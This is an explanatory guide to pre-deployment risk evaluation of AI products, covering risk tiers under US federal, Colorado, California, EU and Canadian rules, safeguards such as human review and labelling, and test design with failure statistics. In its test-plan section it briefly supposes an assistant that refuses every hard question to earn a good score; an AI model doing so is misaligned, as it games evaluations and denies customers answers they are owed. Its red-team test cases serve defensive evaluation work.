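# Risk evaluation before an organisation deploys an AI product, and the safeguards it triggers: human review, user notices, content moderation and labelling of synthetic content

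## What a risk-evaluation gate is

A risk-evaluation gate is a point in an organisation's approval process that a proposed use of AI may not pass until the required evidence and safeguards are in place. A safeguard is a measure that prevents a harm, makes it less likely or lets people correct it. While the proposal is still an idea or a prototype, the organisation works out what could go wrong, tests for it and decides which safeguards to add. A named person then approves or refuses the proposal, and only an approved system goes on to answer customers, screen applications or draft letters that people rely on.

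Suppose an online furniture retailer wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about deliveries, returns and refunds. It pays an AI company for access to a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, and connects the model to its returns policy and order records. A demonstration with ten friendly questions can go well without showing whether the assistant will invent a refund deadline, give one customer's address to another, or produce abuse after a prankster has spent an hour provoking it. These failures would mostly harm customers, who had no say in the launch, while the team that built the assistant has strong reasons to launch it. People also tend to trust such systems by default. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, warns that people may assume AI works well in all settings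 and often see it as more objective than humans. With a risk-evaluation gate, the retailer considers these risks while its plan is still easy to change.

### The sequence

Frameworks differ in their names for the steps, but the work comes to seven of them.

The first step is to register the proposal. The team that wants the system writes down what it will do, who will use it, whose model it runs on and what data it needs, and the organisation adds an entry to its inventory of AI uses. Reviewers can't assess a system they don't know about. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, tells companies in its due diligence guidance to keep an up-to-date registry of their AI systems. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House budget office memorandum also known as M-25-21, requires most US federal agencies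 to inventory their AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of the list.

Next, someone assigns the proposal a risk level, using the register entry and answers to a few questions, such as whether the output affects anyone's job, money or health. The risk level determines how much work the remaining steps involve. For organisations that can't examine every system in depth, the OECD suggests a questionnaire for all new systems and a closer look at any that show signs of high risk. A use is high-impact if its output can significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services; the EU's own legal category is "high-risk", and the legal tests vary. Some proposals should stop at this stage, where NIST puts a first go/no-go decision, once the organisation understands the context and before it starts detailed measurement.

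Testing requires a working version and a set of realistic tasks, and produces error rates and a list of known failures. The retailer could run a few thousand old customer emails through the assistant and compare its answers with the ones staff gave. This doesn't require access to the model's internals. OMB tells agencies without that access to query the service and observe the outputs, or to give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results. The staff's own error rate matters too, because an assistant that gets 2% of refund questions wrong is worse than clerks who get 0.5% wrong but better than clerks who get 5% wrong. NIST notes that such a human baseline is necessary but hard to establish systematically, because AI systems do tasks differently from people.

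The organisation records the results in a written impact assessment, which it completes before deployment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, evidence, likely harms and planned safeguards. In the US federal version, a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system also comments on the assessment.

The organisation uses the list of harms to choose its safeguards, and produces a plan that links each safeguard to a harm and to someone responsible for running it. The testers usually have to test the system again after this, because a filter or a review queue changes how the system behaves and can fail in its own way.

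Some risk remains even when the safeguards work. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the same framework, calls this residual risk and defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 200 refunds a month, and a clerk who checks every refusal catches 150 of them. The residual risk is then about 50 customers a month who lose money that the retailer owes them. The retailer can record that number and have someone decide whether it is acceptable.

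A named person should decide whether to deploy the product, based on the assessment, the safeguards and the residual risk. They can approve it, approve it with conditions or refuse it. A signed decision to deploy despite the residual risk is called a risk acceptance, and OMB requires the signature of the person who makes it. NIST deliberately doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, so two retailers with identical test results could reasonably decide differently.

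The last step is to re-evaluate the system after changes, because an approval covers only the system as it stood on the day of approval. If the AI company replaces the model with a new version, or the retailer lets the assistant pay refunds instead of only explaining them, the old test results may no longer apply. OMB uses the term "significant modification" for a change to the system or its context that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. A new purpose can qualify even if the software stays the same. The input to this step is a description of the change, and the output is a renewed approval, new conditions or a shutdown.

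NIST says that organisations may carry out its framework's functions in any order and should expect to go back and forth between them. The decision, however, must come after the evidence and before the system goes into use. OMB's rules for federal agencies exempt pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but the agency must still apply the practices where it can.

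### Providers and deployers

Responsibility for each part of this work depends on who made the system and who uses it. The usual terms come from the EU AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for high-risk ones and requires openness about certain others. It covers companies and public bodies that supply AI systems in the EU or use them professionally there, including organisations based elsewhere if their systems' output reaches the EU and they intended it to. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the timetable, records that legislators amended the Act in 2026 and that its last rules will apply from August 2028.

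The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Some US laws use the term "developer" instead. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that this authority means responsibility for deciding to deploy the system and for how the organisation uses it. It doesn't require technical control. Employees who follow the company's instructions don't become deployers themselves.

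In the example above, the retailer builds its own assistant on a purchased model and launches it under its own name, so it is both the provider and the deployer of the assistant. The Act calls such a company a "downstream provider", whether the model is its own or comes from another company under contract. The AI company is still the provider of the model. If the retailer instead subscribed to a finished chatbot that carried the vendor's name, and used it unchanged, the vendor would be the provider and the retailer would be the deployer. According to the Commission, a company also becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies someone else's generative system with new training data and then puts it into service under its own name.

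The Act requires a provider to design a chatbot so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and requires a deployer to disclose any deepfakes it produces. A retailer that is both provider and deployer has both duties, and can't assume that its supplier has met them.

### Evaluating a model and evaluating a use

Suppose two recruiters at the retailer now ask for the same language model, one to turn rough meeting notes into readable ones and the other to rank job applicants. The model's benchmark scores are the same for both uses, but the consequences of an error differ. A recruiter who was in the meeting can fix a mistake in the notes, while an applicant can miss out on a job because of a mistake in the ranking and may never find out. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. For federal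 jobs, OMB presumes pre-employment screening to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision.

Evaluating a model means measuring what it can do and how it behaves in general, while evaluating a use means measuring the assembled system, with its instructions, data, users and reviewers, on the task it will perform and for the people it will affect. A model evaluation can't replace an evaluation of the use, because much of the relevant information lies outside the model. NIST points out that a developer often won't know how customers will use its system, and that a deployer may not realise that its own use carries risks the developer never considered. Laboratory results can also differ from what happens in operation.

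EU law assigns responsibility in the same way. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* text, a company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system not already classed as high-risk becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The original provider must then hand over documentation and disclose known limitations, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A retailer that wants to rank applicants with a general-purpose chatbot should therefore read the supplier's terms first.

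Model evaluations are still useful. If a model leaks data or fails at basic arithmetic in general tests, the retailer can easily rule it out for handling refunds. Evaluating every use separately takes a lot of work, so OMB lets agencies streamline approvals for closely related uses with substantially similar risks. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a NIST draft from August 2026 that gives organisations a four-stage procedure for building their own evaluations, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

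### Four common safeguards

Four safeguards come up most often when a proposal reaches the gate.

| Safeguard | What it is | Harm it addresses | Harm it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human review | A person who can change an AI output or decision examines it. | Wrong or unfair results in individual cases | Errors that the reviewer can't detect, or accepts because the system produced them (automation bias) |
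| User notices | A pre-use notice tells people that AI will take part, and an adverse-outcome notice explains a decision that went against them. | Deception about who is answering; decisions that people can't contest | The error itself |
| Content moderation | A content filter checks inputs or outputs against a content policy and allows, blocks or escalates them. | Abusive, dangerous or confidential material | False statements that break no rule |
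| Labelling of synthetic content | A machine-readable marking lets software identify AI-generated content, and a visible label tells people about it. | Impersonation and fabricated images, video or speech | Deception by people who remove the signal or never add it |

How well notices and labels work depends on what people do after reading them. Under the Commission's guidelines, their purpose is to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud, partly by helping people make informed decisions. A customer who knows that software wrote the answer may check the refund deadline. But the notice doesn't correct a wrong deadline, so it doesn't help a customer who doesn't check.

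An organisation can also easily install a safeguard that exists mainly on paper. EU law exempts AI-written text on matters of public interest from labelling if it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of answers to common questions, says that such review means a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, and that a spelling check doesn't qualify. A deployer also can't disclose a deepfake through machine-readable marking alone, because people must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools.

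Safeguards can also cause harm. A filter that is too strict blocks legitimate complaints along with abuse. OMB presumes that using AI to block, remove or hide protected speech is high-impact, so a federal agency that wants AI to moderate public comments may have to put the filter itself through the risk-evaluation gate.

The retailer would probably want a notice at the start of each chat, a filter to keep other customers' details out of the replies, and a clerk to check refused refunds. The EU's marking duty covers generated text as well as images, audio and video, so the retailer also has to consider labelling for its text assistant.

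### Where the practice comes from

The practice of assessing a system in writing before using it is older than today's AI. In the United States, the E-Government Act of 2002 required federal agencies to carry out privacy impact assessments for new systems that handle personal information. OMB's 2025 memorandum still refers agencies to these assessments when they evaluate an AI system's effects on privacy.

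NIST's framework, published in January 2023, extended the approach from privacy to AI risks in general. It groups the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility and set policy), map (understand the context), measure, and manage. At publication, NIST left it to future evaluations to determine whether the framework makes systems more trustworthy. NIST is now revising the text. According to a notice above its *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

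In 2024, OMB memorandum M-24-10 gave federal agencies binding instructions. The 2025 memorandum replaced it after a change of administration, but kept more of it than the political rhetoric suggested. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the new memorandum kept chief AI officers, pre-deployment testing and impact assessments. The main structural change was to merge "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI into one category, high-impact AI. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told IAPP that this would probably be easier for agencies, which now have only one determination to make. Anex-Ries also expected the rules to influence private companies, since those that want to sell AI to the government have to build products that comply.

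## Sorting proposed uses by risk

The risk level depends on the intake record the team files when it registers its proposal. Every proposal needs a record, and many turn out to be harmless, so it should fit on a page. Suppose the retailer's recruiters submit their proposal to rank job applicants.

| Field | The recruiters' entry | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Rank applicants for shop and warehouse jobs by how well they match the advertisement | All four legal tests below can apply to hiring |
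| People affected | About 4,000 applicants a year | They didn't choose the tool, and a mistake could cost them a job |
| Data | CVs and application forms | A model can infer age, sex or ethnicity from them |
| Autonomy | The tool ranks; a recruiter chooses whom to interview | Some laws apply only if no person is really involved |
| Model and vendor | An AI company's language model, with instructions that the recruiters wrote | The supplier's terms may forbid hiring decisions |

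The autonomy entry needs the most care. "A recruiter makes the final choice" could describe a recruiter who reads every application or one who reads only the top ten on each list. The record should therefore state what the recruiter sees before choosing and what happens to applications the tool ranks low. Canadian federal departments answer similar questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire for automated decision systems. Its instructions advise them to find out in advance how the system will assist or replace a person's judgement, who is subject to the decision, how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them.

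The person who assigns the level can then work through the record in order. If the law bans the use, the review ends there. Otherwise, they mainly check whether the decision falls in a sensitive area, such as hiring, credit or health care, and how far the output determines the result. If the output largely determines a sensitive decision, the use goes to the top level. They can sort the remaining uses by how serious a mistake would be and how easily it could be reversed.

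A small detail in the record can change whether a law applies. The retailer's refund assistant is probably outside Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which covers credit, jobs, housing and a few other areas, but not refunds. However, the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), counts instalment plans as a financial service. If the assistant started deciding which customers could pay in instalments, the law could apply to it.

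### The federal test and its presumptions

For US federal agencies, OMB defines a use of AI as high-impact when the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The wording is "a" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one. A ranking that counts for half of a hiring decision could qualify even if an interview counts for the other half. OMB gives no percentage, so agencies have to judge whether an output is a principal basis or a minor input. AI can be part of a sensitive process without qualifying. For example, software that finds interview slots in recruiters' calendars is part of hiring, but its output should not affect who gets or loses a job.

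To make this easier, OMB lists 15 categories in which it presumes AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. Several concern physical safety, such as traffic control, robots and vehicles that could seriously injure people, hazardous chemicals, and medical diagnosis. Others concern decisions about individuals, including criminal suspects, asylum seekers, and applicants for federal benefits or jobs. The list also includes translation when the response is legally binding or the conversation directly informs an agency's decision. A team could easily register a translation tool as ordinary office software, even though a mistranslated answer in an asylum interview could ruin someone's case. The list isn't exhaustive, so an agency still has to apply the general definition to uses it doesn't cover.

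An agency official can rebut the presumption by stating in writing that a use doesn't meet the definition and notifying the agency's chief AI officer. The official doesn't need prior approval, but the chief AI officer can reverse the determination at any time and must give it to OMB on request. The agency must publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as the law allows.

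A good rebuttal would show either that the output isn't a principal basis for the decision or that the decision has no significant effect on anyone's rights or safety. Writing that a person makes the final decision isn't enough, because OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. An official could make a better case with evidence that recruiters score every application themselves and look at the tool's ranking only to catch their own mistakes.

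### Colorado, California and the EU

Colorado has a lower threshold than the federal government. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies when an automated tool's output "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone's education, job, home, finances, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The bill exempts tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. It replaced a 2024 act that had required risk management and impact assessments, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Under the new bill, a covered use triggers notices, record-keeping and a right to request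 human review after a bad outcome.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) sought comment on two possible definitions of "more than trivial". Under the stricter one, an output counts unless its effect on the decision is negligible, even if other factors mattered more. Under the looser one, an output counts only if it is a substantial factor in the decision, and it may not count if independent information played a significantly larger role.

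Both versions apply the same presumption when a decision was consistent with a score, ranking or similar output about an individual, and either the decision-maker reviewed that output or the company used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. The company can then rebut the presumption with evidence. Under the stricter version, it could show that the recruiter recorded a judgement before seeing the ranking. Under the looser version, the recruiter could have seen the ranking first, as long as they also reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, understood it, and had the authority to decide.

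In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the October draft adopted the looser version and kept the presumption. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained recruiter who independently agrees with the tool still triggers the presumption, so a more accurate tool will trigger it more often. This is a fair criticism of the trigger, but the presumption mainly determines who has to produce evidence, and the company has nearly all of it. A rejected applicant can't find out whether the recruiter read the application or only looked at its rank.

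California's rules start on the same day and have a much higher threshold. They apply only to technology that would "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). A recruiter counts as involved if they can interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and change the decision. The rules also cover only businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado has no such size limit and covers nonprofits. In its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), CCIA, a technology industry association, cites California's test as a reason for Colorado to raise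 its threshold.

The EU AI Act sorts uses by risk mainly through lists. Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and democratic processes. It lists particular uses within each area, and a system intended for one of them is high-risk unless an exception applies. The employment uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Under a separate rule, AI in products such as medical devices is also high-risk if existing safety law already requires an outside assessment.

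The exceptions are for systems that don't pose a significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence decisions. Such a system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns or deviations in past human decisions without replacing them, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market. No exception applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about them, such as their likely performance at work.

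### One ranking tool under four tests

Suppose 200 people apply for a job and the tool ranks them. One recruiter reads the top 20 applications and chooses six people to interview. Another reads all 200, uses the ranking as a second opinion, and also chooses six. In both cases the recruiter makes the choice.

| Test | Recruiter reads only the top 20 | Recruiter reads all 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US federal: "a principal basis" | High-impact | High-impact if the ranking is still a principal basis; an official can argue in writing that it isn't |
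| Colorado: "materially influence" | Covered | Presumed covered if the choices match the ranking; the employer can rebut this |
| California: "substantially replace" | Open to dispute | Outside the rules, if the recruiter is competent and free to disagree |
| EU: listed use | High-risk | High-risk |

The federal row assumes the employer is an agency hiring its own staff. When the recruiter reads only 20 applications, the ranking effectively rejects the other 180, so it is hard to deny that the ranking is a principal basis for the result. Having a recruiter involved doesn't take the tool out of the federal category, which would require evidence that the ranking contributed little.

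Colorado's proposed presumption clearly fits the first recruiter. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a commentary from an employment law firm, describes a nearly identical case, in which a recruiter looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. In one example from the state's draft rules, an AI hiring score counts equally with the interviewers' scores, and the employer must disclose the AI to a rejected candidate.

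In California, the answer depends on what the recruiter does. The second recruiter analyses the ranking together with the applications and can overrule it, so the tool doesn't replace human decision-making. The first recruiter does the same for 20 people, but the other 180 were rejected on rank alone, so the employer would have a weak argument that a human took part in rejecting them.

In the EU the tool is high-risk in both cases, because hiring is on the list and ranking applicants by suitability is a form of profiling. A recruiter's involvement helps meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems but doesn't remove them.

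An organisation sorting its own proposed uses would do better to follow the federal and EU approach and ignore human review when it assigns the risk level. Human review is a safeguard, and at intake nobody has tested it. If the promise of a reviewer lowers the level, the organisation can skip the testing that would have shown whether the reviewer catches errors. The argument for California's approach is that it rewards companies for giving a person real control. An organisation can keep that incentive by counting human review later, when it calculates the residual risk.

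### When a level triggers fixed safeguards

A risk level is most useful if it automatically triggers particular safeguards. Canada's federal government has such a system, based on the questionnaire mentioned above, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, its impact and the data. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum risk points, determines which of four levels applies.

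The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out what each level requires. The table below follows the 2023 text, which the government has since amended, so a department would need to check the details against the current version.

| Level | Risk score | Peer review | Notice | Human involvement | Approval to operate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
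| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | The system may decide alone | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice, plus a published description of the system | A person must make the final decision | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice, plus a published description of the system | A person must make the final decision | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

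Departments can also satisfy the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. They must also explain decisions more fully at higher levels. At Level I, the department publishes a general explanation of common results. At the highest levels, it must give people an explanation with any decision that denies them a benefit or service. Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias before launch and telling people how they can challenge a decision.

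Fixed requirements leave much less to negotiate. If the launch is late, a manager can't agree to drop the peer review, and the team knows from the start how much work to expect. Departments fill in the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase and again before launch, since the system they build may differ from the one they planned. They must also publish the final results, so outsiders can question a low score.

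But sharp boundaries also create problems. Suppose a system scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%. That puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision and the deputy head must approve the system. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the deduction reduces the score to 76.5, or 45%. The system falls to Level II, where it may decide alone and needs no special approval. The mitigation questions cover useful things such as consultations, data quality and privacy, but doing well on them doesn't necessarily show that the system is accurate enough to decide alone.

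Adding up points also lets low scores in one area offset high scores in another. The type of decision contributes at most 8 points and its impact at most 52, while the data questions contribute up to 55. A system with the maximum score for decision type and impact, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, which would put it at Level II. A real project would almost certainly score points in other areas, but this offsetting is a reason not to use the score as the only test. An organisation could set a minimum level for listed uses such as hiring, as OMB's presumptions do, and use the score to sort everything else.

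### Where sorting goes wrong

The organisation that wants to use or sell a system usually classifies its risk, and the team proposing the system often answers the risk questions. That team has a deadline and knows that a higher risk level means more work. It can get a lower level without lying. If the system ranks applicants, for example, the team can describe the ranking as "decision support", count only the applicants who are interviewed as affected, or decide that a wrong rejection is reversible because the applicant can apply again next year.

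Under the Canadian scoring rules, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question selects the option with the lowest score. A team that buys a system from a secretive vendor could therefore score lower than a team that has investigated the same system and found problems. An organisation that borrows the questionnaire should give unknown answers the highest score instead, so that its teams have a reason to find out.

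Peer review can miss projects that were scored too low, because it starts only after scoring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance for reviewers (2025) requires peer review for projects at levels 2, 3 and 4, so a project that its team wrongly rates at Level 1 never reaches the experts who might have noticed the mistake. The simplest remedy is for someone outside the proposing team to confirm every level, especially the low ones. OMB's rules for US federal agencies come close to this, because the chief AI officer tracks the determinations and can overturn them.

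There is little evidence about how often organisations misclassify their uses. *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*, a Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consultation on the Canadian directive, drew requests for stronger oversight, more user-friendly questions and better assessments. The Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page lists a guide intended to make questionnaire answers more consistent. These sources suggest that the quality of answers varied, but they don't give an error rate or show whether the errors mostly led to scores that were too low.

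An organisation can measure its own error rate with little effort. Each year, someone who wasn't involved could pick 30 old intake records at random, assign each a risk level without seeing the original one, and compare the two. If the levels differ for 10 records, and the second reviewer rated 6 of them higher and 4 lower, the intake questions are probably unclear. If the reviewer rated all 10 higher, the teams are probably understating the risk in their answers. The comparison only covers registered uses, so the organisation also needs to look for unregistered ones, for instance by checking software invoices against the register.

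General-purpose assistants are hard to sort because they have no single purpose. If the retailer gives its staff a chatbot "for office work", the intake record looks harmless. A recruiter can then paste in 200 CVs and ask for the best ten, using the chatbot as the ranking tool without a new record or risk level. Colorado's statute partly addresses this problem. It exempts chatbots that give consumers information or generate content for them, if nobody markets, configures or intends the chatbot for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits that use. The exemption protects suppliers from responsibility for every possible misuse, but it is less reassuring inside a company, where staff may never have read the policy.

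Registering each use of the assistant makes more sense than registering the assistant once. The retailer could approve a short list of purposes, such as drafting emails and summarising meetings, and require a new intake record for anything else. It could also search the chatbot's logs for prompts that contain CVs. This would reduce staff privacy, but without some check the retailer can rely only on a written policy.

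Several low-risk uses can also add up to a high-risk one. Suppose the recruiters use one tool to write job advertisements, another to summarise CVs, a third to suggest interview questions and a fourth to draft rejection letters. Each could get a low risk level, and Colorado's exemptions would probably cover some of them. Together they could affect who applies, what the recruiter knows about each applicant and what the applicant gets to say. A summary that regularly leaves out part-time work can damage someone's chances as much as a low score can, though it contains no ranking. The register should group entries by the decision they contribute to, so that a reviewer can look at all the AI in the hiring process at once.

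Volume matters for a similar reason. A wrong answer about delivery times may do only minor harm, such as keeping one customer at home for an afternoon, but an assistant that handles 100,000 enquiries a year and gets 1% wrong will do this to a thousand people. The Canadian instructions suggest more frequent reviews for systems that have high volumes or affect many people.

### Fast lanes for similar uses

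Most proposals don't need a long assessment. Suppose the retailer receives 60 proposals a year, and 40 of them are requests to summarise or draft text that a member of staff will check. If a full review takes three days, those 40 would take 120 working days, leaving reviewers less time for the applicant ranking tool. Staff who have to wait two months for permission to summarise a meeting may also stop registering their uses, and reviewers would then not hear about the risky ones either.

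A fast lane avoids this by approving a type of use once. The retailer could let any team use a particular model to summarise internal meetings, as long as someone who attended checks the summary, the meeting doesn't concern an individual's job or health, and nothing goes to customers automatically. A team that meets these conditions would file a short record and start the same day. OMB permits streamlined approvals for similar uses on the same principle. Two uses don't count as similar just because they share a model.

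The conditions must be specific enough for a busy team to notice when it no longer meets them. "Low-risk internal use" is too vague, because a manager could in good faith apply it to a summary of someone's performance review. "No meetings about an individual's job" is much harder to misread. The retailer should also check a few fast-lane uses each month and remove from the fast lane any pattern that teams repeatedly use where the conditions aren't met.

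## Testing the product before release

For a fast-lane use such as meeting summaries, an afternoon of testing with a few dozen examples may be enough. The retailer's refund assistant needs a written test plan, because most of its answers will reach customers without a clerk reading them first.

### Writing the test plan

The plan starts with a list of the failures that matter. "Inaccurate answers" is too broad an entry, because a wrong showroom opening time harms a customer much less than a wrongly refused refund. A useful entry describes a failure that two people reading the same conversation would both recognise, such as a refund deadline that differs from the policy. The list should also state whether a refusal to answer counts as a failure, because otherwise an assistant that refuses every hard question could get an excellent score.

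Next, the testers collect cases. A random sample of last year's emails is much better than questions the team makes up, because people who know the returns policy ask clear questions about it. Real customers forget the order number, ask three things at once or describe a sofa as "the grey one". The old emails include no attempts to trick the system into writing abuse, and serious cases may be too rare to turn up in a random sample, so the testers should add both kinds and report them separately. Two experienced clerks then work out the right answer to each case from the policy, and a third settles disagreements. The testers shouldn't rely on the replies clerks sent at the time, because some were wrong.

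The testers should write down the pass marks before they see any results. A team that has spent four months on an assistant and then measures a 4% error rate will find reasons why 4% is fine. For a version of the assistant that can also pay small refunds, the plan might look like this:

| Failure | Test | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer about a refund or delivery | 1,000 random past emails | Error rate no higher than the clerks' on the same emails |
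| Right answer to one wording, wrong answer to another | 200 questions in four wordings, five runs each | All 20 answers correct for 95% of the questions |
| More errors for some groups | 1,100 emails from people writing in a second language and 1,100 from others | Error rates within 2 percentage points of each other |
| Another customer's data in a reply | 3,000 attempts with fake accounts | None |
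| Abuse or an invented discount after provocation | Two weeks of attacks by outside testers | The team fixes every weakness, and a repeat attack fails |
| A refund that the policy forbids | 3,000 requests in a copy of the order system | None |

Testers have to run test cases through the whole product, meaning the model, its written instructions, the documents it retrieves, its tools and any filters, because many failures start outside the model. If the document store still contains last year's returns policy, even an excellent model may quote the wrong deadline.

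Giving the clerks the same emails makes the comparison with the existing process more precise, because the testers can focus on the emails that only one side got wrong. For example, the assistant alone might get 15 emails wrong and the clerks alone 5. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. OMB also wants agencies to consider costs and customer experience when they compare an AI system with their existing process.

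The first round of tests usually leads to changes. If the team rewrites the assistant's instructions and reruns the same 1,000 emails, the score will rise partly because the team has fitted the instructions to those emails. The retailer should keep a separate set of emails that the team never sees and use it only for the final measurement.

### How many clean trials are enough

Even if the assistant completes 300 test conversations without disclosing another customer's data, its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, since any higher rate would make it even lower. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this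 approximation the rule of three.

If 300 trials produce no disclosures, the upper bound on the disclosure rate is 1%. If the assistant then handles 100,000 conversations in a year, the test result is compatible with as many as 1,000 disclosures that year.

The retailer needs 3/0.0001, or about 30,000, trials without a failure to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the retailer would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures. A product that meets the target can also fail this test by chance. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the target, the chance of 30,000 trials without a failure is only 22%.

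Few teams can check that many conversations by hand, so making the failure impossible is often better. If the order database returns only the logged-in customer's orders, the assistant can't look up anyone else's. Testers can then check that restriction directly, which is much easier than estimating how often a rare failure occurs.

The rule of three fails if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the 300 conversations are really 30 old emails, each reworded ten times. If the assistant handles one version of an email well, it will probably handle the others well too, so the extra versions add less information than new emails would. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each email and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.2, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 107 independent ones, and the bound rises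 from 1% to 2.8%. If all ten versions always succeed or fail together, the trials are equivalent to 30 independent ones and the bound is 10%.

Running more trials doesn't fix an unrepresentative test set. Suppose 5% of a retailer's customers ask its assistant about gift cards, the assistant gets a fifth of those questions wrong, and the test set contains none of them. Gift card questions alone would produce a 1% failure rate in use, but the retailer could run 30,000 trials without seeing a failure.

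For more common errors, the testers should report a range. Twenty wrong answers in 1,000 give an estimated error rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. If the maximum allowed error rate is 3%, the estimate is within the limit but the upper end of the interval is above it, so the plan has to specify which one counts.

### Consistency

An assistant that answers a question correctly once may answer it wrongly for the next customer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, all at Google, measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The set consists of 136 original questions and three close variants of each. The researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models.

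The usual measure is single-try accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. The researchers' stricter measure is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four runs each, which means 16 correct answers. Suppose a model answers each question six times and gets one of the 24 answers wrong. Its single-try accuracy for the family is 96%. But only a third of the ways to pick four of the six runs for that question avoid the wrong answer, so the family scores 33% on the stricter measure.

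The top five models got 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the stricter consistency measure. Small gaps between models also widened, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and 29.4 points on consistency. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions it got right on only some runs. Running each question once would reveal the consistent errors, but testers need repeated runs to find the unstable answers.

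Rewording a question can also change whether a model answers it correctly. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had failures on only one wording, and the models answered the other three correctly every time. The correlation within families was only 0.09 to 0.20. By the correction above, four wordings are worth about 2.5 to 3 independent questions, so a tester learns quite a lot from each new wording.

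The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so these percentages don't show how often models fail ordinary questions. Individual human raters got 91% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. The researchers didn't measure how consistent people were across the variants. Visual mistakes made up 73% of wrong answers, so the results are more worrying for an assistant that judges photos of damaged furniture than for one that only reads text.

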